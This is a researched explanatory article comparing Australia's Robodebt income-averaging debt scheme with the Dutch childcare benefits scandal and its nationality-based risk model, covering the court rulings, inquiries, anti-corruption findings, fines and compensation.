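On 27 November 2019 Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to. The government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were all unlawful, The Canberra Times reported in *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. Because the judge did not have to choose between two arguments, *Amato v Commonwealth* is best treated as an admission that a court put on record, although news reports called it a ruling. It formally decided only Amato's debt, though the government had used the same method on hundreds of thousands of others.

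The legal ground was narrow. The Social Security Act tied entitlement to fortnightly income, so a debt existed only if the government had paid too much in a particular fortnight. To claim a debt, the decision-maker needed evidence of the person's earnings in that fortnight. Dividing the annual income in Amato's tax record by 26 produced a fortnightly figure, but Justice Davies's orders noted that there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned her income evenly. Her failure to answer letters did not prove that assumption either.

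According to a filing in one of the test cases, published by Victoria Legal Aid, the department already had evidence about the relevant fortnights, the income the claimant had reported at the time, but had not properly evaluated it. The department also could have obtained information from her employer but had not.

Under the court orders, the debts were therefore unlawful because they lacked evidence, regardless of whether a person had reviewed them. Debts that officers had calculated by hand from averaged income alone were unlawful for the same reason. A computer that used an employer's true fortnightly payroll figures would not have broken this rule, even if nobody had looked at the case. In EU law, by contrast, the absence of a person can itself make a decision unlawful. The removal of staff mattered in Australia because they had previously obtained the payroll records.

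Human Services had reason to doubt its figures from the start. Its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department. Some of the differences may have been small, but they showed that averaging could not replace checking people's actual pay.

### Refunds and compensation

In 2020 the government cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and began refunding what people had paid. It also settled a class action led by Katherine Prygodicz for A$112 million on top of the refunds. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. It came to less than A$300 per person who had paid money, before legal costs.

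Published totals for the scheme differ mainly because they count different things.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 381,000 people | Those who had paid all or part of an unlawful debt, about A$751 million in total |
| About 433,000 people | Everyone against whom the government had claimed such a debt, paid or unpaid, about A$1.76 billion in total |
| More than 600,000 debts | Debts that a public service union considered in question in 2019 |
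| 681,292 reviews | Cases handled under the revised system from early 2017, including some that ended without a debt |

The "almost 400,000" people in Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* are those who had paid. The union's figure in Global Government Forum's *Australian court case reveals flaws in 'robo-debt' benefits programme* is higher, partly because one person could have several debts. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government's statement when the Royal Commission reported, refers to more than 500,000 victims. That number matches neither count of people in the table, and may include some whom the department investigated without claiming a debt.

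Claimants reopened the Prygodicz case after the Royal Commission heard evidence about what officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The agreement needed the Federal Court's approval and came before Justice Beach in 2026.

Robodebt also failed to save money. It brought in about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) gives the net loss as A$565 million. The 2025 settlement would take the loss past A$1 billion.

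### The Royal Commission on automation

A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. She heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The documents included the emails and legal advice that campaigners, senators and tribunal members had lacked. She delivered her report on 7 July 2023.

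Holmes went further than the Amato orders on the role of people, concluding that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes a related passage saying that debts based on incorrect or misapplied data "were issued with no review". The court orders set out why the debts were unlawful, and the Royal Commission explained how so many reached people before anyone noticed.

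The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said people affected should have a clear path to review, departments should explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. These measures would make errors easier to find and contest, but they do not require an officer to check each decision in advance, so a wrong decision could still take effect before a person saw it.

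Holmes was firmer about vulnerable recipients. She recommended that staff contact a person before removing a marker of vulnerability from their file, and that these markers no longer expire automatically. She also wanted departments to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-level welfare decisions. Both of these proposals address ways the department had escaped scrutiny.

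In November 2023 the government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations, fully or in principle. The government counts only 56 in total, apparently because it leaves out the last one, which has no number and calls for repealing the Cabinet exemption from freedom of information law.

A year later, ministers announced that the government had fully implemented 28 of them. Services Australia, which had replaced Human Services, reported completing 25 of its 26 recommendations, according to the Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*. But the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), from the same month, marks several recommendations addressed to Services Australia as "ongoing", possibly because 11 of the 25 were still awaiting independent assurance.

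By November 2024 the government had changed Cabinet rules to require new proposals to state whether they need legislation, but both automation recommendations were still "ongoing". The following July the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare charities, complained in *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* (2025) that important work remained. An April opinion article in The New Daily (2026) argued that nothing had changed on the legal framework or the monitoring body.

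In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms better protect individual rights and have some untested potential to address systemic harm, but do little about the structural causes.

### The corruption investigation and the officials' defence

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of its report. In April 2024 the NACC decided to take no action. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* recounts that hundreds of people complained, and an independent inspector found that the head of the NACC had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the matter and decided in February 2025 that the NACC should investigate. Investigators then heard 39 people in private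 over 35 days. In September 2025, while the investigation was under way, ACOSS objected that nobody responsible for the scheme had yet been publicly held to account in a way that delivered justice.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015. Those officials had warned that averaging needed new legislation. After meeting them, Withnell deleted the reference to averaging from the proposal and added a statement that the way income was assessed would not change. The Commission also found that Serena Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017.

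It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Campbell; Scott Morrison, the former social services minister who later became prime minister; Annette Musolino, the Human Services chief lawyer; and Catherine Halbert, a Social Services official. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to investigators were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

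These findings differ from the Royal Commission's on several points. Holmes found that Campbell stopped the consulting firm PwC from delivering a critical report on the scheme so that the Ombudsman would not learn the scheme was unlawful. PwC gave the anti-corruption investigators eight documents, none of which recorded an instruction from the department to leave the report unfinished. Holmes also found that Wilson deliberately withheld the instructions behind the 2014 legal advice, but the investigators thought it more likely that she had not considered them relevant.

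Wilson denied intending to mislead and said she had believed a colleague's assurance that the scheme would not use averaging. The investigators accepted that she believed this in March 2015, but not that she was still confident of it by January 2017. The wider defence at Human Services was that averaging had long been used as a last resort. This persuaded some lawyers and officials at the time, but the scheme had dropped the search for real figures that used to come before averaging.

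Ministers mostly defended themselves by pointing to what officials had told them. In 2023 Morrison rejected all the Royal Commission's adverse findings, including that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, claimed vindication. He had some grounds, since the investigators blamed his failure to recognise misleading advice on shortcomings in the departments. Stuart Robert, the minister responsible in 2019, offered "no apologies" for collecting debts when he announced the end of averaging. By 2023 he described himself as the minister who had worked to get legal advice and close the scheme. Christian Porter, social services minister in early 2017, knew that the scheme used averaging. The New Daily (2023) reported Holmes's finding that the department would probably have discovered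 the scheme was unlawful if Porter had promptly asked for advice on its legal basis.

A separate disciplinary inquiry found that Campbell had breached the public service's code of conduct 12 times and Leon 13 times, according to The New Daily (2024). It found that Campbell had caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate. Both women had already left the public service.

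The anti-corruption body's handling of the case has since come under inquiry. In September 2026 the economist John Quiggin made a submission to a parliamentary committee examining the body's performance. In *The case for abolishing the NACC*, Quiggin (2026) argued that the law, as the body interprets it, gives it little or no capacity to act against politicians and senior officials.

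## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the officials behind the risk score

The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, kept officials involved in its decisions, whereas Robodebt removed them from most cases. From 2013 the authority used a computer model to pick out applications that were likely to be wrong, and an official then checked each one by hand. Other officials investigated whole groups of parents for fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

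### Advances first, accounts later

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96 percent for low-income households and about a third for high earners. The tax authority pays advances based on parents' estimates of their income, often before anyone has checked the application. It works out the final entitlement later and reclaims any excess. In a speech presenting a later parliamentary inquiry, van Nispen (2024) said this system had shifted large financial risks onto the people who used it.

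The law had no general hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for benefit disputes, had recommended one in 2004. A parliamentary committee later questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. According to its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020), the cabinet refused to include the clause because it believed the benefits division had to make so many payments that it needed to work like a machine, and exceptions would disrupt it.

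Until 2011 the division had an inadequate computer system and checked applications only after payment, sometimes up to five years later. Fraudsters took advantage. In spring 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected rent and healthcare benefits using false addresses. Frans Weekers, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, promised more checks before payment.

The finance ministry gave the benefits division €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it earned the money back every year by cutting unjustified benefit payments. The division's managers worked towards this target until 2019. Amnesty International calls this arrangement a perverse incentive to seize money whether or not the division's suspicions were correct. Weekers testified that he knew about the funding arrangement but not that managers were guided by it.

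### How the model chose applications

The fullest account of the model is in the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) report of July 2020, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The regulator began looking into the tax authority's use of nationality after a tip-off in 2017. The report describes the following process.

1. A parent applies for the benefit or reports a change. Software calculates the amount and prepares a draft decision.
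2. Each month, the risk classification model checks all applications and changes against a scorecard with several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare location. Each indicator carries points, and the total gives a risk score between 0 and 1.
3. The 100 applications with the highest scores go to officials. The tax authority has also described the cut-off as a score of 0.8, topped up with the highest scores below that.
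4. The computer turns the remaining drafts into formal decisions and prepares the advances for payment, unless staff have selected a case for some other reason.
5. An official examines each selected application. The official may simply check the data, or may telephone the parent, ask for documents or invite the parent to a counter. After approving or correcting the application, the official releases the payment, including any arrears.

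The tax authority built the scorecard by training a model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. Staff kept adding examples and retraining the model. A model trained this way reproduces the standards of whoever sorted the examples. If officials had classed applications with missing signatures as incorrect, the model would have given higher scores to parents with untidy paperwork, even if none of them had cheated.

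One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible results differed by nine points. The head of the benefits division said that not being Dutch raised the risk of an incorrect application but could not produce a high score on its own. Citizenship has some legal relevance, because foreign parents must be lawfully resident to receive the benefit. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it treated foreign parents the same whether or not they were entitled to the benefit.

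The Data Protection Authority confirmed from documents that the model used the citizenship indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018. The tax authority says its use began in 2013. The tax authority dropped the indicator after retraining the model showed that citizenship no longer helped to predict errors. The regulator found that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the state secretary for finance, told parliament that the regulator had decided on a penalty in November 2021. Computable reports a fine of €2.75 million for the benefits division's handling of nationality data, which included practices outside the model.

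### What the official could see

In 2020, the Data Protection Authority found that officials could not see which indicators lay behind a risk score. It quoted the tax authority's written statement that the employee "does not know why the system selects a case". Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials received no information about why an application had a high score, but it relied on the Data Protection Authority's investigation, so its report is not independent confirmation. The tax authority's statement is still strong evidence, because the tax authority was admitting a weakness in its own process.

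The officials knew that the model had ranked a file among the riskiest, but not why. If they had known that distance was the main factor, one phone call might have revealed that the childcare centre was next to the parent's workplace. They could have disregarded citizenship if they had known that it was the main factor. Instead they had to search the whole file for a fault, and the benefit had so many conditions that parents could easily have made a mistake somewhere.

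Amnesty reports that when parents asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, the tax authority often gave no answer. An official who did not know what had triggered the check could not have told them.

Amnesty goes further than its source in stating that selection by the model immediately suspended a parent's payments. The Data Protection Authority found that selection could delay an advance, and the tax authority told it that staff paid any arrears after approving the application. A delay could still hurt a family with a childcare bill to pay, but it differs from stopping a benefit and demanding repayment of money the family has already spent.

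The regulator also concluded that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to the model, because an employee assessed each selected application. Yet it found in the same report that the employee could not see why the application had been selected.

### The fraud team and CAF 11

In summer 2013 the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team to pursue "facilitators" who organised large-scale benefit fraud. It concentrated on childcare organisations, including agencies that match parents with childminders. Its investigations usually started with a tip from the police, a municipal health service or another part of the tax authority. The tip might concern inconsistent hours or many logins from one internet address.

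Staff then collected data on the parents connected with the tip, including their income, family ties and nationality, and summarised it in a "quick-scan". Colleagues met every two weeks to decide what to do next. They had no fixed policy and relied mainly on their own experience. According to the tax authority, the risk model did not choose the team's cases, though staff sometimes looked up the scores to see whether a tip involved many high-risk applications.

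Officials also singled out nationalities without using the model. In one case, the tax authority found false deductions for donations in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, filed from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. In January 2014 benefits staff responded by retrieving the records of every Ghanaian citizen who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. Their own quick scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The tax authority says it took no further action against the Ghanaian applicants, but the Data Protection Authority could not confirm this.

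A month later, after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again, staff retrieved the records of 363 Bulgarian applicants. They classed 246 as risky and decided to write to them.

The best-known investigation, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency and, by the National Ombudsman's count, 232 families. In September 2014 the tax authority abruptly stopped the families' advances for that year. A few months later, most of them heard that it had rejected their claims and wanted back what it had already paid. The Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, an advisory committee appointed by the government, concluded in its final report, *Omzien in verwondering 2* (2020), that stopping the advances was unlawful. But it found that the families had suffered less from the stop than from the "institutionally biased" way officials then examined their claims.

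Officials therefore did review the CAF 11 parents' documents, but they assumed from the start that the parents were dishonest. The parliamentary committee found that a single missing document could lead the tax authority to reclaim several years of benefit. The team's weekly reports showed that staff thought it unlikely that parents had acted in good faith and could prove their claims. Yet the team had investigated the agency, consulted the tax crime service and public prosecutors, and concluded that the agency had not committed fraud.

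Senior officials knew that the collective approach would harm innocent people. They described it as "80 percent wrong, 20 percent right", meaning that about one parent in five would have done nothing wrong, but they had no data to support this ratio. In 2015 they noted that they should discuss the "dilemma" with politicians. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared. The committee found no record of what anyone had done about it.

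In late 2013 the social affairs ministry started a project to drive bad childminding agencies out of business by stopping parents' benefits, which also cut off the agencies' income. The proposal called parents with faulty records "fraudulent parents", and noted that most agencies and parents had something wrong with their contracts or timesheets. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister who approved it, later testified that he had not realised the project would pursue agencies largely through parents' finances.

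### The all-or-nothing rule

Parents had to pay the part of the childcare bill that the benefit did not cover. If a parent had not paid this contribution in full, or a contract lacked a signature, the tax authority reduced the benefit for the whole year to zero and demanded full repayment.

The statute did not clearly require this. Van Nispen blames parliament for leaving a key provision, Article 26, unclear. In 2009 the benefits division asked the state's lawyer whether it could reduce the benefit to zero when parents had paid no contribution. The lawyer advised that the division could set a lower amount after assessing each case, and that there was room for a proportional approach. He considered the strict reading no more than arguable. The division chose the strict reading anyway because it believed the parents were fraudulent.

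The Council of State accepted the strict reading, and the tax authority took this as approval to continue. The authority then extended the rule from missing contributions to administrative errors, and the Council accepted that too. Each ruling made it harder for officials to choose a milder interpretation. In 2012 Weekers at first wanted the parents in one case to pay only their missing contributions. After another Council of State ruling that December, his officials told him that the law required full repayment, and he gave way.

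Suppose a low-income family has a childcare bill of €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 96 percent of it, or €11,520, and the parents must pay the other €480, which is €40 a month. They miss the last two payments, a total of €80.

| Treatment of the missing €80 | Parents repay |
|---|---|
| All or nothing: no benefit for the year | €11,520 |
| Collect only the missing contribution | €80 |
| Proportional: benefit is 96 percent of the €11,920 paid for childcare | €76.80 |

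Under the strict rule, the parents repay 150 times as much as under the proportional one, and they have already spent the money on childcare. The rule also costs poorer families more. A high-income family with the same bill would receive 33.3 percent of it, or €3,996, so the same mistake would cost that family about a third as much. Real debts could be larger. Uijlenbroek (2020), a former head of the tax authority, recalled repayments of tens of thousands of euros in a written statement, *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek*.

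Parents who could not repay could ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford. Officials refused if they thought the parent had acted with intent or gross negligence. The family in the example would then have to pay €480, its contribution for a whole year, every month for two years.

The tax authority applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019, mostly over childcare benefit. The government later checked a sample and judged 94 percent of those labels unjustified by the standards of 2020, either because officials had not properly recorded or explained their reasons or because intent or gross negligence was not evident. A common reason for the label was a parent's late report that childcare had ended. In many cases no second official had checked the decision.

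Amnesty International states that the tax authority automatically labelled anyone who owed more than €3,000. The parliamentary committee, which Amnesty cites, describes a February 2016 memo that proposed doing this without any check, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans quickly. But the committee could not establish whether officials had adopted the proposal.

### What the tax authority and ministers said

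The tax authority told the Data Protection Authority that an official assessed each selected application and contacted the parent if necessary. This account applies to the check that followed a high risk score, not to CAF cases, where the tax authority stopped payments to a whole group before investigating individual parents.

Peter Veld, a former head of the tax authority, testified that he had accepted the tougher approach on condition that people could get wrong decisions corrected. The parliamentary committee found that this was hardly possible. The tax authority did not explain its decisions clearly, and it handled objections slowly and not independently of the official who had made the first decision.

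Parliament also heard a milder account than the facts supported. In 2013 Weekers warned that the tougher checks might affect honest citizens, for example by making them wait longer for their money. He did not mention that the tax authority would stop the benefits of whole groups, and he later testified that he had not known this. At the end of that year, the cabinet wrote to parliament that deliberate fraud and honest mistakes were different and that the government's response should be proportionate, but the all-or-nothing rule did not distinguish between them.

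In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a critical report on CAF 11. The next month Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, told parliament there was no sign that parents had suffered unnecessary harm from the stopped payments and repayment demands. He later called this answer "idiotic". A specialist in the benefits division had written a memo in March 2017 setting out the division's mistakes and arguing for compensation, but officials had not told Wiebes about it.

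The tax authority also gave the Data Protection Authority false information. In July 2017 it wrote that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits division conceded that this was incorrect or incomplete. In January 2020 the division's systems still held second nationalities for 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had misled his staff several times.

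Some of the authority's answers were accurate but misleading. It told the Ombudsman that a second nationality was not a reason for selection, and the Data Protection Authority later confirmed that the model did not use second nationalities. But the model had used Dutch citizenship as an indicator, and someone who asked about nationality would have wanted to know that.

### How much the algorithm mattered

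Amnesty International centres its report on the model, which it presents as a discriminatory system that chose the targets while officials gave the appearance of human review without understanding its results. The evidence supports much of this account. The model counted foreign citizenship as a risk, officials could not see when it had done so, and parents could not challenge a score they did not know about. Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and does not claim that it caused all the damage.

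The model appears to have selected only some of the parents who were harmed. At 100 applications a month, officials would have checked 1,200 a year because of the model, or about 0.2 percent of the roughly 583,000 households that received the benefit. At that rate, they would have checked 8,400 applications from 2013 to 2019, far fewer than the number of people labelled as intentional or grossly negligent. This is a rough comparison, because the monthly figure comes from the regulator's investigation in 2019 and 2020 and may have been higher in earlier years.

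The timing also suggests that people and policy caused the harm. The benefits division had asked about the all-or-nothing rule in 2009, four years before it introduced the model, and was already stopping benefits for groups of parents. The parliamentary committee blamed the government, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts. Van Nispen's inquiry also traced the harm to political choices about the law.

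Even if the model had ignored citizenship and explained every score, an official who found that the family had missed €80 in payments would still have demanded €11,520 under the strict rule. With a proportional rule, the family would have owed €76.80, even if the tax authority had kept the flawed model. "Token" only partly describes the officials who checked the model's selections. They could telephone parents, ask for documents and approve payments, which staff under Robodebt often had no chance to do before a debt went out. But they didn't have the reasons for the score, and once they found a fault, the strict rule gave them little freedom to respond in proportion.

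Law, policy and suspicion therefore explain most of the financial damage, but the case for this reading has two weaknesses. Parliament had excluded risk profiles and blacklists from the committee's assignment, so the committee's emphasis on law and policy does not show that the model was unimportant. The claim that the model did not choose CAF cases comes from the tax authority, which had already misled the regulator about nationality. The regulator was investigating nationality and the committee was investigating political decisions, so neither set out to count how many of the harmed parents the model had selected.

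The harsh rule also made the model's discrimination more dangerous, because a small mistake found in a check could cost a parent €11,520 instead of €76.80. If two parents had made the same mistake, an official was more likely to check the one without Dutch citizenship.

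## How the Dutch scandal came out and what it changed

Parents in the CAF 11 fraud investigation began objecting to the tax authority's decisions in 2014, but the government did not agree to compensate them until late 2019. In the meantime a lawyer, the National Ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament each uncovered part of what had happened. The parliamentary committee that questioned ministers under oath in 2020 (the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag) reported that the government at first saw CAF 11 as an isolated case whose problems the tax authority had already solved.

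### A lawyer who could compare cases

The tax authority wrote to each family separately, so a parent who lost the benefit had no easy way of knowing that more than 200 other families had received the same letter. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer with several clients among them, could compare their cases. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), the report of the National Ombudsman's investigation into CAF 11 (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), records that the parents' lawyer complained to the Ombudsman's office in February 2016. She complained on behalf of three clients that decisions on seven objections were overdue. She also pointed out that the tax authority had stopped the benefit of all 232 families who used one childminding agency.

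The tax authority had visited 20 of the agency's childminders in November 2013 and reported faults at many of them, often in their timesheets. The lawyer had seen seven of the inspection reports, and none of those recorded any shortcomings. The inspectors had advised the benefits division to invite every parent to a counter with their documents. The division stopped the money first:

- 9 July 2014: staff entered in the computer system that the advances would end on 1 September.
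- 15 July: a letter told parents that they would receive no more benefit that year.
- 21 July: a second letter invited them to send in evidence.
- 21 August: a formal decision limited their entitlement to January to August.
- 20 October: another letter told them that they had no entitlement for any part of 2014.
- 21 November: a formal decision confirmed this.

Stopping the benefit helped create the later debt. Without the benefit, many families could not pay the childminder from September. The tax authority then applied its all-or-nothing rule and reclaimed the benefit for the first eight months as well.

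Parents who went to court often had to argue from incomplete files. The parliamentary committee found that officials did not treat openness and completeness as guiding principles when they compiled files for court cases. In several instances, officials had chosen what to release based on the legal or political outcome they wanted, and had supplied information late, in part or not at all. They could withhold or black out passages containing civil servants' "personal policy views". The committee accepted that this could be legitimate but found that officials regularly stretched the term too far. A judge who received such a file had the authority to overturn the decision but might lack the information needed to justify doing so.

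### The Ombudsman's report and an unused memo

The Ombudsman's investigators could demand explanations from the tax authority and examine how it had treated the whole group. Parents had filed 390 objections, and the authority missed the legal deadline for 41 percent of them, by an average of 18 months. It did not tell parents in its letters which documents were missing or inadequate, and it never gave those who had sent in documents a chance to supply more. It could not confirm how many families it had cut off, so the investigators used the agency's figure of 232.

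The Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, concluded in August 2017 that the tax authority had been disproportionately harsh and could have prevented wrongful payments with milder measures. He recommended an apology and a payment for the distress, but could not order either. On 8 September officials sent the state secretary a note on the legal consequences of apologising. The note appears among parliament's papers as the Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang* (2017).

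Van Zutphen had also warned that CAF 11 resembled a 2015 case in which 3,745 families waited three to six months for a different child benefit while officials checked their entitlement. The resemblance was reason enough to look for more cases, although his findings on CAF 11 covered only one agency.

The benefits division already had a more damaging document. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist there, had written an internal memo arguing that parents were owed compensation, but her superiors set it aside. The memo was a legal opinion from inside the division, whereas the Ombudsman's role was to judge whether officials had behaved properly. The parents and their lawyer could not use the memo because they did not know about it. In 2024, Palmen became the state secretary responsible for compensation.

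Within about a year, the tax authority (Belastingdienst) conceded the central point, admitting in a 2018 document that it should have established whether parents were entitled to the benefit before stopping it. The admission did not lead to full compensation. In 2019 van Zutphen, the national ombudsman, again asked for a solution for all the families, whom he now counted as 235. He quoted letters from their children, one of whom wrote that the family could not buy toys.

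### Two members of parliament and two newsrooms

Pieter Omtzigt belonged to the Christian Democrats, a governing party, and Renske Leijten to the opposition Socialist Party. Ministers have to answer questions from members of parliament, so the two could get official explanations on the public record and return to them when new facts emerged. When Omtzigt asked questions in 2017, Eric Wiebes assured him that there was no sign of unnecessary harm to parents. The questions also led Wiebes's successor, Snel (2017), to send parliament the tax authority's reply to the Ombudsman.

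In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, Omtzigt described parents who had sent in their documents, been told that something was missing but not what, and sent them in again. He said the original grounds for stopping the benefit had turned out to be wrong. Members of parliament depended on accurate answers, but the parliamentary committee found that ministers and officials had repeatedly given parliament late, incomplete and incorrect information.

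In 2020, the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that the tax authority had kept secret blacklists for two decades, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). The lists contained both credible and unsubstantiated suspicions of fraud, and people on them could not find out why they were listed or defend themselves. Being listed also raised a parent's risk score in the childcare benefit model, so an official who could not see the reasons for a score could not tell that an unchecked tip had contributed to it.

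The reporting also encouraged people to blame the model for too much. Politico's article opens with Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children who received a demand for more than €100,000 in 2012. The article dates the model to 2013, so the model cannot have selected her for that demand. The article also describes dual nationality as a major risk indicator, although the model did not use it.

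### The court that upheld the strict rule

Parents who kept appealing ended up at the Council of State, which for years upheld the all-or-nothing rule. The parliamentary committee found that the administrative courts had contributed substantially to keeping in place a rule that the statute did not require. It particularly criticized the courts for having "reasoned away" general principles of good administration, which should have protected people in distress.

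The judges were independent of the tax authority and could overrule it, which they did in some CAF 11 cases. Before the Ombudsman reported in 2017, the Council of State had already rejected the tax authority's practice of reclaiming benefits for the first eight months of 2014. In a later case described by Nextens, the Council accepted that a family had been unable to pay for childcare from September to December because the benefit had stopped so suddenly. These rulings helped families whose payment problems the tax authority had caused, but left the strict rule in place for everyone else.

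In October 2019 the court changed course and held that the tax authority could set the benefit in proportion to what parents had paid. A family that had missed €80 of a €12,000 bill no longer had to lose the whole year's benefit. The court did this by reinterpreting the existing law, which supports the committee's view that it could have done so earlier.

The court apologised to parents in 2021, and its own review of its rulings that year concluded that it had kept to the strict line for too long. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the later parliamentary inquiry found that the court had continued to approve the all-or-nothing approach even after the disastrous consequences were known.

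### Findings and fines

The parliamentary committee published its report on 17 December 2020. Its eight members included Leijten, one of the tax authority's main critics, but also members of governing parties. The committee complained that even its own requests for information received slow and sometimes incomplete answers. It concluded that parents had "not had a shadow of a chance" for years, and that officials and ministers had repeatedly put off a solution. It considered explanations such as the division of responsibility between ministries and the fear of financial, legal or media consequences, but accepted none of them as an excuse.

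Parliament told the committee to concentrate on ministers and senior civil servants, and left the role of lower-ranking officials out of the assignment. The report is therefore strong evidence of what the people in charge knew and decided, but it contains much less about how individual officials examined parents' files.

The data protection authority fined the tax authority twice. It announced the €2.75 million fine over nationality data in December 2021. In April 2022 it added €3.7 million over the blacklists, because the tax authority had no legal basis for processing the information and had kept it too long. Aleid Wolfsen, the regulator's chair, said that for more than six years the tax authority had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters, and that some had been refused payment plans or debt restructuring as a result. Both fines were for misusing data, and neither penalised the poor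 quality of the officials' assessments, because the regulator had accepted that an official's assessment kept the model outside the EU rules on fully automated decisions.

Michiel van Nispen, a Socialist MP, chaired the full parliamentary inquiry that reported in February 2024. It looked at earlier policy and at other public bodies. According to Dutch News, it concluded that cabinet and parliament had failed, government services had acted illegally and the legal system had fallen short. Several services had registered nationality as a risk factor. Journalists and politicians had pushed each other towards tougher measures, especially after the 2013 reports of fraud by Bulgarian gangs. The inquiry warned that a similar scandal could happen at any moment because the underlying patterns remained. It recommended wider access to legal aid, a budget of €100 million for the data protection authority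 and more personal contact between officials and the public.

In 2022 Alexandra van Huffelen, the digital minister and formerly the state secretary in charge of benefits, made a new promise of human review. She told Politico that government decisions based on AI should be "always treated afterwards by a human person". Officials had already reviewed the childcare model's selections, so her promise alone would have changed little for the parents it selected.

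### The resignation and the election

The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. Menno Snel had already resigned as state secretary in December 2019, and Lodewijk Asscher, the former social affairs minister, stepped down as Labour Party leader just before the cabinet resigned. Few administrative scandals cause a national government to resign, and no Australian government resigned over Robodebt.

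But in the election two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again and gained a seat, while Leijten's Socialist Party fell from 14 seats to nine. Rutte formed a new government with the same four parties in January 2022. *Hollow rights victories*, a commentary from OpenGlobalRights, cites their return as a reason to doubt that the resignation brought real accountability. The cabinet also gave up little time in office, because it resigned shortly before a scheduled election.

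Despite this result, voters may still have thought the scandal important. They were voting during the pandemic and on many other issues, and a party can gain seats overall while losing some supporters over one issue. There is stronger evidence that the scandal hurt some individual politicians than that it did lasting damage to the governing parties.

### Compensation in 2026

The government set up a separate agency to assess parents' claims. Parents could apply until the end of 2023. The agency first did a quick test, then a fuller assessment in which a caseworker examined what had happened in each year and recorded the parent's account. The figures below come from the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the finance ministry's progress report, and from the state secretary's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

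| At the end of 2025 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parents who had applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Average award after assessment | €40,418 |
| Spent on the whole scheme | About €6.9 billion |
| Budget for the whole scheme | €11.3 billion |
| Objections still open | 8,703 |

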